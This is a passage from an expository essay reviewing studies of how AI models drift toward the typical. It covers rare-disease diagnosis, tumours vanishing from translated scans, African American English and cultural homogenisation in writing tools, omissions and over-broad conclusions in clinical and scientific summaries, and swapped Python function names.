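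MAI-DxO got 17% of the cases wrong, so it named a common disease in place of a rare one in at most 17% of them. But the cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses most of them because they are difficult or instructive, not because they are typical. Some involve common conditions, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, but a system that diagnosed unusual diseases too often would still do well on them.

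Microsoft AI reports that MAI-DxO got 80% of more typical emergency cases right, while physicians got 47%. This helps to rule out a habit of suspecting rare diseases, which would make such a score hard to achieve. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a smaller lead in a separate study, where an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and physicians in 55%.

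The comparison with physicians makes the system look somewhat better than it should, because generalists would normally refer the hardest cases to specialists. This matters for deciding who should diagnose patients, but it has little bearing on whether the system overlooks rare diseases. To find that out, researchers would have to break down the results by how common each disease is, because a system could get 80% of emergency cases right overall and still miss most of the few patients with rare diseases.

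### Can a model name rare diseases too often?

Chen and colleagues tested the opposite error. They collected 157,525 cases, about 27% of which involved a rare disease, and had models use the information available at the first visit to estimate each patient's risk of having one. Given a random patient with a rare disease and a random patient without one, GPT-5 assigns the higher risk to the patient with the rare disease about 90% of the time. This is evidence against the claim that the model overlooks rare diseases, but the result could partly reflect the sources, which include published case reports as well as hospital records. If the rare diseases came mostly from the published reports, the writing style would have been a clue.

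Chen and colleagues' own screening model, RareAlert, caught 78% of the patients with rare diseases and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the others. Of the patients it flagged, 82% had a rare disease. That figure is so high partly because 27% of the patients studied had one, whereas Chen and colleagues put the share in the general population at 3.5% to 5.9%.

Suppose 1,000 people visit a clinic and 50 have a rare disease. With the same error rates, RareAlert would flag 39 of those 50 and about 62 of the other 950. About six in ten of the people it flagged would not have a rare disease. Flagging them could still be worthwhile if the follow-up is a cheap blood test, but not if it is a biopsy.

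The same problem affects any model that developers train or select on collections of rare cases. Such a model can learn that rare diseases are common, and in a clinic it would overestimate the chance that ordinary patients have them. The obvious remedy is to adjust the model's probabilities to match how common each disease is among the clinic's own patients.

### Unusual patients with ordinary diseases

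Some patients are unusual because a common disease looks different in them. A heart attack, for example, can cause nausea and tiredness without chest pain. By Bayes' rule, a common disease is often still the more likely diagnosis when the symptoms are unusual for it. Suppose a common disease affects 1 person in 100 and causes an odd set of symptoms in only 2% of its patients, while a rare disease affects 1 in 100,000 and causes those symptoms in all of them. Out of ten million people, 2,000 will have the symptoms because of the common disease and 100 because of the rare one. The common disease is 20 times as likely, even though the patient looks like a textbook case of the rare one.

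A model could misdiagnose a patient with unusual symptoms by comparing them with those of the average patient with each disease. This can lead it away from the most common diagnosis. Missing unusual patients is therefore a separate problem from missing rare diseases, and correcting a model for one could make it worse at the other.

Two studies suggest that models are more likely to miss a rare disease in patients who have fewer of its documented features. In *MIMIC-RD*, patients whose disease the models found had more of these features than patients whose disease they missed. Yang and colleagues grouped 4,306 patients by how many of their disease's documented features appeared in their records. RareSeek-R1 had the right disease among its first five guesses for 84.0% of patients with more than four features and 78.7% of those with one or none.

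A gap of five points is small, and it is hard to interpret because the records with few typical features seem to have contained fewer features altogether. Some of these patients may have been unusual, while others may just have had short records. Even a good predictor would do worse with less evidence, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that the model leaned too far toward the average.

The models' high scores on COPD in Wang and colleagues' study provide little evidence about unusual patients with common diseases. The researchers chose cases with a clear and consistent diagnosis and left out patients whose other serious illnesses might make the diagnosis less clear. A pull toward the textbook case would do the most harm to the patients they left out. A better test would select typical and atypical patients with one common disease and equally complete records, then compare the models' errors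 with those of a statistical model that has the same information.

### Tumours that disappear from scans

Generative models also produce medical images, and the pull toward the average can remove evidence of disease from them before anyone makes a diagnosis. An MRI scanner can take several types of picture of the same brain, each showing some tissues better than others. *Image translation* turns one type into another, which could spare the patient a second scan. In 2018, Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues showed that image translation programs can remove tumours from brain images or add them to images of healthy brains.

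The cause was what the programs learned to imitate. One common training method rewards a program when its pictures, taken together, are hard to distinguish from a collection of real scans of the target type. If that collection contains only healthy brains, a tumour makes a picture easy to spot as a fake, so the program learns to leave tumours out. It learns to add them if most of the brains in the collection have tumours. A picture that omits a patient's tumour can still earn the reward because it can look like a real scan.

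When the tumour is clearly visible in the original scan, the whole change is excess pull, as with Naomi Bowman's eyes. Training on pairs of scans from the same patient reduces the problem because the program is penalized for every tumour it removes, but such pairs are harder to collect.

*Image reconstruction* is different because some of the information is missing. To shorten an MRI scan, the scanner takes only some of the usual measurements, and a program infills the rest. A small lesion may leave only a faint trace in the measurements taken. Suppose 1 in 1,000 scans has a lesion at a certain spot, a lesion always leaves a trace there, and noise leaves a similar trace in 1% of scans without a lesion. When such a trace appears, the probability of a lesion is about 9%.

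The most probable picture then shows healthy tissue. A program that minimises the squared error would show a spot at about a tenth of its real brightness, which a radiologist could easily overlook. Both pictures are correct by the criteria used to produce them, but a doctor would want to know about a 9% chance of a lesion, and no single clean picture can show that chance. Drawing several pictures at random would at least reveal that the spot is uncertain.

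Some programs deliberately use the pull toward the average to find lesions. Developers train a model only on scans of healthy people, so that it learns to reproduce only healthy tissue. Given a brain scan with a tumour, the model should produce a healthy version of the same brain, and subtracting one image from the other should leave the tumour. The developers don't need labelled examples of every disease, which is an advantage for rare ones.

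The method works only if the model changes the tumour and leaves everything else alone. Suppose healthy tissue usually has a brightness of 50 and a tumour has 80. If the model redraws the tumour at 55, the difference of 25 stands out. A model that copies its input too faithfully might redraw it at 78, and the tumour would go unnoticed. But a model that pulls strongly toward the average also changes features that are unusual but healthy. It might redraw a healthy structure with a brightness of 70 at 54, and the difference of 16 could set off a false alarm. The program detects only what is unusual, so a doctor still has to decide whether it is a disease.

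## What happens to dialects and other minority ways of writing?

An unusual sentence may be grammatical. More than 30 million people speak African American English, a dialect with consistent rules. In "he be walking to school", the uninflected "be" means that he does this regularly, so a program that corrects "be" to "is" changes a habit into a single event. In "can't nobody tell you it wasn't meant for you", "can't" and "nobody" form one negation, meaning "nobody can tell you". Someone who thinks that two negatives always cancel out would read the opposite.

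A careful translation, such as "He usually walks to school", keeps the meaning but no longer sounds like the person who wrote the original. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed and observed 13 Black American users of AI writing tools. The tools failed to recognise common names and expressions, and the users found the corrections hurtful and alienating.

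A shift to standard English counts as a pull toward the average only if the writer didn't ask for it.

### Six models and 17,479 tweets

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model continues in dialect when the writer has started in it. The study used 17,479 tweets that earlier researchers had attributed to African American users based on location and social networks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into standard English. Wu and colleagues then split both versions at matching points into an opening and a continuation. In the paper's example, the dialect version opens with "I was finna call you later" ("finna" means "about to") and continues with "but I hadda finish my homework first". The standard continuation has "had to" instead of "hadda".

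Six open models, which anyone can download and inspect, had to choose the better continuation for each opening.

| Model | Chose standard English after a standard opening | Chose standard English after a dialect opening |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 80% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 79% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 71% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 49% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 | 66% | 37% |

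Four of the six models chose standard English more often than not, even when the writer had started in dialect. DeepSeek-R1 chose it about half the time, whether the writer had started in dialect or in standard English. Gemma 3 usually matched the dialect.

These percentages depend on where the tweets are cut. When Wu, Emami and colleagues moved the cuts, Phi-4 chose the dialect continuation after 60% of dialect openings instead of 40%, and all six models chose it more than half the time. Their explanation is that models avoid a continuation taken from the other version when it repeats or skips a word where the two parts meet. That is plausible, but a result this sensitive to the cut is weak evidence of how often a model would abandon a dialect.

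Their main measure is therefore the probability that a model gives to each continuation, which doesn't require the model to answer a question. For any opening,

preference for standard English = log P(standard continuation | opening) − log P(dialect continuation | opening)

The bias score adds a model's preference for the standard continuation after a standard opening to its preference for the standard continuation after a dialect opening. A model that favoured the matching continuation by 20 in both cases would score 20 − 20 = 0. The scores ranged from 35 for Llama to 89 for Gemma, and they hardly changed when the researchers split the tweets at a different point. Per token, all six models gave standard continuations a higher probability even after a dialect opening.

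Yet Gemma, which had the highest bias score, also matched the dialect most often when it had to choose. A low probability for one dialect sentence doesn't mean that a model will write standard English, because informal spelling varies so much. Suppose that after some opening words, a writer would use "had to" 40% of the time, "hadda" 25%, "had ta" 20% and "hadta" 15%. A model with exactly these probabilities would look biased toward standard English whenever "had to" was compared with one of the other spellings. It would still write a non-standard form 60% of the time if it sampled from these probabilities, but never if it always picked the most probable form.

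The translations probably exaggerate the preference too, because Gemini's sentences are tidy, while the tweets contain typing habits unrelated to dialect. One tweet capitalises nearly every word and ends in "Hang Upp", and its translation ends in "hang up". The translation would be more predictable to any language model. The audit also covers only tweets, which are more informal than most writing, and only open models with at most 70 billion parameters. It can't show whether the best closed models behave the same way.

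Wu, Emami and colleagues also sorted the tweets by grammatical feature. Tweets with double negation, as in "ain't nobody", had the highest bias score in every model, perhaps because so much writing about English treats it as an error. Constructions such as "she done finished" had fairly high scores. Habitual "be" and forms such as "we was" had lower ones, though still above zero. The lower score for habitual "be" is mildly reassuring, because changing it to "is" alters the meaning. But the researchers compared different tweets, so the ones with double negation may have been unusual in other ways.

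### Changing the model from the inside

The researchers then tried to reduce the bias by *activation steering*. Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes a text. For 7,000 matched pairs of openings, they subtracted the activations for the standard version from those for the dialect version and averaged the differences. The average gave them a direction from standard English to dialect.

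To find out where to apply the dialect direction, they scrambled the dialect words in 1,200 other tweets and restored the original activations one layer of the model at a time. They picked the four layers where this best recovered a preference for dialect. Adding a multiple of the direction at those layers pushes the model toward dialect without retraining.

| Method | Increase in dialect choices after a dialect opening (percentage points) |
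|---|---|
| An instruction about dialects | 2–6 |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 5–10 |
| Fine-tuning | 6–12 |
| Steering | 18–24 |

With steering, the models chose the dialect continuation 50% to 66% of the time, and their choices after standard openings changed by at most three percentage points. The underlying probabilities changed less, with bias scores falling by 7% to 21%.

Without steering, Gemma matched the dialect only 43% of the time in this test, compared with 63% in the main audit. The gap is puzzling because, although this test used a separate set of 2,000 tweets, chance alone would rarely shift the result by more than two or three points. Steering raised Gemma's figure to 61%, which is no better than its unsteered result in the audit.

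The instruction also gave models little reason to match the dialect, because it told them to judge only by meaning and ignore dialect-specific wording. Someone who wants a model to match their dialect would ask for the opposite. In a separate check, the researchers asked for the "most stylistically consistent" continuation instead of the best one. This made three models choose standard English one to seven points less often after dialect openings, but it didn't help with Phi-4 or Gemma. Simple requests may therefore do little for these models, though newer models may follow such requests better.

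The best evidence for steering comes from a blind comparison, in which three native speakers on the research team read steered and ordinary continuations of 200 dialect openings. They judged the steered continuation the better match for the writer's dialect in 73% of cases and the ordinary one in 10%. They found exaggerated dialect in 35% of the ordinary continuations and 5% of the steered ones, so an ordinary model can evidently overdo a dialect as well as abandon it.

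### How often do speakers use the dialect themselves?

Speakers of African American English don't use its distinctive grammar in every sentence, so a good continuation of their conversation often contains none of it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) compared models' writing with what speakers of the dialect actually said, using 100 excerpts from recorded interviews. Each model read five turns of conversation and a short description of what the next speaker would say, then wrote that turn 50 times. A classifier checked the results for five grammatical features, including habitual "be" and double negation.

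The classifier found at least one feature in 14% of the speakers' real turns, compared with 7.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 7.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's figure fell to 5.0% when it reasoned before answering.

This is closer than the tweet audit to a test for excess pull, because the models drew their words at random from their unaltered probabilities. A program with well-founded probabilities would use the features about as often as the speakers did, even if it knew little about each speaker. These models used them between a third and just over half as often, so their probabilities were probably tilted toward standard English. But with only 100 real turns, the speakers' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. The descriptions of what to say may also have nudged the models toward standard English, since another language model had drafted them.

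Gemini with reasoning was the best of the three systems at recognising the five features in the interviews but used them least, so ignorance of the dialect doesn't explain the shortfall. Similarly, models that could list the features of rare diseases often failed to use that knowledge when diagnosing patients. The three systems tested on dialect are small commercial models from 2025, and their 50 versions of a turn tended to be very similar.

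### How reward models score the dialect

Part of the tilt may come from post-training, when developers often train a language model to write replies that score well with a *reward model*, a program that rates replies. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, then used fixed rules to convert the prompts and replies into African American English. The reward models picked the better reply 70% to 89% of the time in standard English, and their accuracy fell by an average of four percentage points in the dialect.

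Some of the mistakes were serious. One reward model correctly favoured a refusal when a user asked in standard English for their partner's iPhone PIN, but it favoured a reply that gave the PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to standard replies than to dialect replies, even when the prompt was in dialect. The gap was nearly as large after a dialect prompt (0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations) as after a standard one (0.39 to 0.96).

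The results were quite different for 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Nine reward models preferred the dialect version, six preferred the standard version and two had no clear preference. The penalty in the main test may therefore partly reflect awkward conversions. In an earlier check, speakers of the dialect had rated texts with the converted spelling only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the human texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models aren't designed to score. Neither test therefore settles how the models would treat a natural reply in dialect.

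### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

A writing tool can also change what people say about their own lives. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 of the 118 participants, chosen at random, got suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

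The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 is the closest match in meaning. They also made a writer's country harder to identify. A simple classifier's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% overall and from 82.9% to 60.0% for emails, only slightly better than the 55% it would have scored on the emails written with suggestions by always guessing "Indian". A request for leave needn't mention any food or festival, so the drop for emails suggests that style changed as well as subject matter.

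Most of the movement was toward American writing. With suggestions, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to that of unaided Americans, while Americans' writing moved 0.12 closer to that of unaided Indians. Better grammar doesn't explain this difference, because errors fell by about the same amount in both groups. Texts within each country also became more alike, so part of the effect is a pull toward GPT-4o's style.

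Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions often described religious rituals, such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi. Those with suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. One description of biryani written without suggestions mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while one written with them praised its "rich flavors and spices". The evidence that suggestions changed people's topics is weaker. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but 13.9% of Indians with suggestions wrote about Christmas, compared with 12.5% of those without. Three Indians with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food and none without them did, but these numbers are too small to show much.

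Pizza or sushi may be a fair first guess when somebody has typed only "My favorite food is" in English. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the text made an Indian context clear. But a wrong guess from autocomplete, unlike a wrong survey prediction, becomes part of what the writer says if they accept it. On average, GPT-4o wrote about half of the text that Indians produced with suggestions, compared with 42% for Americans. Indians also finished 35% faster with suggestions, so many people may think the time saved is worth the influence on their writing, particularly for work emails.

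### Do speakers want a model to imitate them?

Many Black Americans don't want a model to write in African American English, at least not in every setting. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about which kind of English a model should use in settings such as customer service, education, email and text messages. Most preferred either standard English or a setting that let them choose. They leaned toward standard English for email and were more open to a model automatically matching the user's dialect in text messages. Employers and schools have often discriminated against people for using the dialect, so a writer may have good reason to want standard English.

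Sandoval and colleagues also asked 228 Black Americans to rate continuations of interviews and tweets, without telling them whether a person or a model wrote each one. The models had instructions to use the dialect and several examples of it. On a scale from −2 to 2, raters scored the real interview continuations 0.18 for containing features of the dialect and GPT-4o mini's 1.18. On average, the raters didn't find the models' interview continuations mocking or offensive, but they rated Llama 3's tweet continuations as slightly mocking, at 0.14, compared with −0.79 for the real ones.

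Some individual replies were caricatures, which the averages don't show. Mixtral, an older open model, wrote "ah managed tuh keep mah grades up" in a reply that at least one rater strongly agreed was mocking. In another interview, where the question was whether the speaker liked a school, Llama added a childhood in "tough neighborhoods" and a speech about struggle and resilience. This resembles GPT-3.5's stories about African American men who rise above prejudice. In these cases, the model pulled the speaker toward a stereotype of their group rather than toward standard English.

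Asking a model to match the user's dialect can make its responses worse. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues in which such instructions increased stereotyping and reduced the model's comprehension. They also cite an experiment by Sarah Finch and colleagues in which speakers of a dialect liked chatbots less when the chatbots used more of its features.

### What a fair default would preserve

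These preferences mostly concern how a chatbot talks rather than what it does to a user's own words. A reply in standard English doesn't misrepresent the user, and many dialect speakers want one. So it isn't necessarily a fault that the reward models score standard replies higher, even when the prompt is in dialect. A sensible default is to reply in standard English and let users switch.

An editing program should keep the writer's dialect unless they ask for something else. It can correct "Upp" to "up" without changing "he be walking" to "he is walking". If someone asks it to "fix" a paragraph, it could offer one version with only the slips corrected and another in standard English. When it translates, it has to keep distinctions such as the one between a habit and a single event.

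For autocomplete, the best guide to a writer's dialect is the text so far. A program should use dialect about as often as the writer does, because adding it to every sentence would exaggerate it in the way that speakers dislike. When the text gives little evidence of dialect, as with "My favorite food is", the program could wait for a few more words before suggesting anything.

Answers should also be equally good for everyone, whichever dialect the reply is in. For *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) had a language model convert exam questions into African American English, then gave both versions to seven models. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on social science questions fell from 85% to 71%, and its explanations became simpler. The models are old, and the conversion may have made some questions harder to understand. But the test would be easy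 to repeat on current models, preferably with questions written by speakers of the dialect.

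## What do summaries do to the exceptional parts of a text?

When a program summarises a text, its input includes the unusual details. If it turns an unusual fact into an ordinary one, missing information can't explain the error, though it could when ChatGPT predicted incomes from age, race and gender. But a summary has to leave out some details to save space.

This patient note is invented for illustration:

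> A 61-year-old woman came in with pneumonia. Her fever has gone since she started doxycycline, but we have observed her for only 24 hours. She takes 15 mg of methotrexate once a week for arthritis. Her brother nearly died from a reaction to a general anaesthetic.

A faulty summary might read:

> 61-year-old woman with pneumonia, cured by doxycycline. Takes 15 mg of methotrexate daily for arthritis.

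The summary *omits* the brother's reaction, which matters because dangerous reactions to anaesthetics can run in families. It *removes a qualification* that matters because 24 hours is too short to tell whether the pneumonia is cured. It also *replaces an unusual detail with the usual one* by making the methotrexate dose daily. People take most tablets daily, but a daily dose of methotrexate can kill. All three changes make the woman look more like an ordinary patient with pneumonia.

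### What clinical summaries leave out

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) examines GPT-4's summaries of doctors' notes on 100 emergency visits. A typical note had about 800 words and a typical summary 235. Doctors who compared the two found that 47% of the summaries left out something clinically relevant, 42% contained invented information and 10% contradicted the note.

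The most common omission was an abnormal finding from the physical examination, such as a heart murmur. The reviewers checked only for abnormal findings in that part of the note, so the result doesn't show whether the summaries omitted them more often than normal ones. Most omissions were fairly harmless, and the average score for potential harm was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 7. Two could have led to permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had raised the alarm for a possible stroke, and another left out the patient's eye pressure measurement.

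Replacements were rarer. One of GPT-4's summaries described an abnormal pelvic scan as normal. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports a summary in which a "severe" narrowing of a heart valve became "moderate". Surgeons who reviewed summaries for *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* found a few that had standardised specific wording about medication. But GPT-4 also turned a negative bedside test for stroke into a positive one, so such errors don't always make the patient seem more ordinary. These studies found too few replacements to show whether most of them do.

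Kahl and colleagues asked ten doctors to try a summarising tool built into their hospital's record system. The doctors' comments on 147 summaries included 46 complaints about missing information and only five about false information. One summary didn't mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes the tool summarised. Other omissions occurred because the tool could process only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so some notes never reached the model.

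Both studies used versions of GPT-4 from 2023. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 25 hospital stays. They trained a program on past hospital records to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor's summary would cover. The program then listed sentences that it ranked highly but that were missing from Gemini's summaries, and two doctors each reviewed the top ten for each summary. Both doctors confirmed at least one important omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, with an average of 2.8 per summary.

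Lin and colleagues didn't mix in any unimportant sentences as a control, so the doctors may have been too ready to agree. The program is also poorly suited to finding exceptional facts. It ranks sentences by what doctors usually include, so it could give a low rank to a kind of fact that rarely appears in summaries, even if that fact is important for a particular patient.

These studies also don't show that models omit more than doctors do. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated records, clinicians rated the AI's summary above a clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it hadn't left out important information. Both kinds of summary had about the same number of inaccuracies.

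Omissions are harder to notice than false statements, because a reader who sees only the summary has nothing to check. Language models that grade clinical notes also have more trouble noticing omissions than false statements, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

### Scientific findings without their limits

The best evidence on lost qualifications comes from summaries of scientific papers. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: describing a result as true of a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

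According to one abstract, two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts, and how many of some models' summaries of them, contained at least one broad conclusion.

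| | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, though they didn't test it, that mentioning inaccuracies may have led the models to produce more of them, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one.

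A summary can be short without broadening the original conclusions. Experts wrote short summaries of 100 medical articles for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*, and their conclusions weren't significantly broader than those in the articles. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high as in the experts' summaries.

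Some of these changes are harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee count any shift from "reduced" to "reduces", which many readers would see as a matter of style. They also report that the older models added new recommendations in at most 5% of summaries and removed existing ones about as often. The percentages in the table therefore overstate how often a summary would mislead a doctor. The harm falls mainly on patients who differ from the people in the trial, because their doctor would have learned from the missing details that the result might not apply to them.

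Picking the most probable word doesn't seem to cause the broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee produced 400 of the summaries at a temperature of 0, which makes a model take the most probable token at nearly every step. Those summaries had 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion than summaries produced at a temperature of 0.7. The wide gap between Claude and Llama suggests that the problem depends on how developers train a model. The newest models in the study date from early 2025.

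### Do minority opinions survive?

When the text is a collection of opinions, the exceptional part may be a person's whole contribution. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarise opinions on two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. For each question, 1,000 Americans wrote their opinion and the models summarised all 1,000. A separate program, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

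Participants who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' got lower scores, by up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and these scored 0.03 lower for tariffs and 0.04 lower for AI. Randomly chosen groups differed by at most 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the gaps.

The two minorities were mostly different people. One participant who felt out of step had written that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and more data was needed, which is a common view. Another used AI to help ferment kombucha and didn't think this was unusual.

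The gaps are small, and the scores are rough, since the scoring program's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48. Even an excellent summary of 1,000 opinions would represent the common ones better, because it can't mention them all, and a report for policymakers can probably leave out the mention of kombucha. To show that the models neglect minority opinions too much, researchers would need a benchmark, such as summaries of the same length by careful human writers.

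One remedy is to count opinions before summarising them. *REFER* (2025) gives a language model several roles, in which it counts how often each opinion occurs, writes a summary, checks it against the counts and revises it. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that prompts of this kind help larger models more reliably than smaller ones, which may fail at the counting. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) instead selects a small set of reviews with the same mix of opinions as the whole collection and summarises only those. The resulting summaries put less weight on the majority's views.

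Both methods aim to give each opinion its fair share of the summary, which does little to preserve the rarest ones. If one person in 1,000 holds an opinion, a random sample of 50 people will include it only about 5% of the time.

### Do different texts get similar summaries?

If a model pulls every text toward the same typical summary, its summaries of different texts should be more alike than the texts justify. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a small Llama model to summarise Reddit posts by imitating human-written summaries. They then trained a copy of it further to score well with a reward model, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

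After RLHF, the model's 16 summaries of the same post were much more alike. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike in wording and meaning, but a third measure, which counts contradictions between sentences, showed no clear difference. The reward model's preferences can't fully explain the change. When Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each post with the version without RLHF and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, summaries of different posts stayed about as varied as before.

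Summaries can also become more alike because they share a style, without losing any facts. Kirk and colleagues didn't check whether the unusual details of each post survived.

Xie and Xie, who found that ChatGPT's income predictions varied less when it was given little information about each person, ran a similar experiment with text. They took 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers and had ChatGPT write new versions from four levels of information: the paper's subject, its title, a summary of the abstract, or the full abstract with a request to refine it. They measured how similar the abstracts in each set were to one another. The less information ChatGPT was given, the more alike its abstracts were, and only the versions based on the full abstract were nearly as diverse as the originals.

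As with the incomes, lack of information alone doesn't explain this, because random draws from well-founded probabilities would have been as varied as the real abstracts. The versions written from summaries show what can happen when somebody expands a summary back into a full text. The summary has already lost some of what made the paper distinctive, and the model then fills the gaps with typical material. The same could happen to a patient's details if one program summarizes the hospital notes and another drafts a referral letter from the summary.

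### Doesn't a summary have to drop what is rare?

A 235-word summary can't hold everything in an 800-word note, and most readers want the main points, so it often makes sense to cut rare details. But saving space doesn't justify replacing a rare detail with a more common one, because "weekly" takes up no more room than "daily". It is also a weak reason to remove qualifications, which often need only a few words, such as "so far" or "in adults".

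Rarity is the wrong criterion even for judging what a summary leaves out. If 199 people give a phone charger five stars and one gives it one star because it caught fire, the average rating is still 4.98, but many buyers would choose a different charger if they knew about the fire. A single one-star review complaining about the colour of the cable would be just as rare, but hardly any buyers would miss it if a summary left it out.

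A better test is whether the omitted detail would change a reader's decision, which depends on who the reader is. In the invented note, the brother's reaction doesn't affect the choice of antibiotic, but an anaesthetist would need to know about it. Kahl and colleagues think some of the omissions occurred because the tool they studied used one fixed prompt for emergency doctors and primary care doctors, who look for different things. If a program isn't told who will read its summary, it should keep any detail that could matter a great deal to a likely reader.

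Researchers could test this by giving some people the full text and others only the summary, then comparing their decisions. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a similar experiment, in which eight physicians answered questions about patients' records, sometimes with a model's summary and sometimes without. But the physicians always had the full record, so they could look up whatever the summary lacked. A stricter test would withhold the record when physicians had the summary, and would include patients with one exceptional fact that should change their treatment.

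A cheaper version uses a model in place of the physicians. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier method, MED-OMIT, that weights each omitted fact by how much it changes a simulated list of possible diagnoses. This could fail for rare diseases. If the model that generates the list favors common diseases too heavily, the clue to a rare one will get little weight.

For public consultations, the test is only a minimum, because people who took the trouble to write may deserve to appear in the summary even if their opinion wouldn't change the decision. Policymakers would at least know these people exist if the summary included a line such as "about 50 of the 1,000 respondents objected for other reasons".

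## Does unusual code get turned into ordinary code?

Running a program usually shows whether it does what it should, whereas readers can disagree about whether a summary left out something important. A program can also be extremely unusual and still be entirely correct, because the rules of the programming language determine what it does, regardless of how rarely people write similar programs. So if a model is given the whole program, any pull toward what similar programs usually do is excess pull.

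### Two swapped functions

The programming language Python has a built-in function called `len`, which counts the characters in a text, and another called `print`, which displays something on the screen. Python also lets programmers give these names new meanings. The first line of this example swaps them:

```
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

A model now has to write the rest of the function. In ordinary Python, it would write `print(len(x))`. After the swap, `print` counts and `len` displays, so the correct answer is `len(print(x))`. If x is "cat", this displays 3. The usual version displays "cat" and then crashes, because `len` now returns nothing for `print` to count.

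In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) made 1,000 tests of this kind from real functions on GitHub, where programmers share code. In every test, every model gave the customary version a higher probability than the correct one. Larger models in the OPT and GPT-3 families favored the customary version more strongly, while models trained mainly on code showed no clear trend with size. Chat models that saw both versions and had to pick one did little better. Anthropic's were right 10% to 18% of the time and OpenAI's less than 4%. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the models' familiarity with ordinary Python made them do worse than chance.

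Small models still failed two years later. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) repeated the test and found that GPT-4o mini was right 1.65% of the time and GPT-4.1 nano 2.8%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1 nano's score to 14.35% but hardly helped GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, got 94% on a tenth of the test. It probably did better because reasoning gave it a chance to work out what each name meant after the swap. The test had been public since 2023, which could have helped DeepSeek-R1, but it evidently didn't help the other two models.

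### When a plus sign means minus

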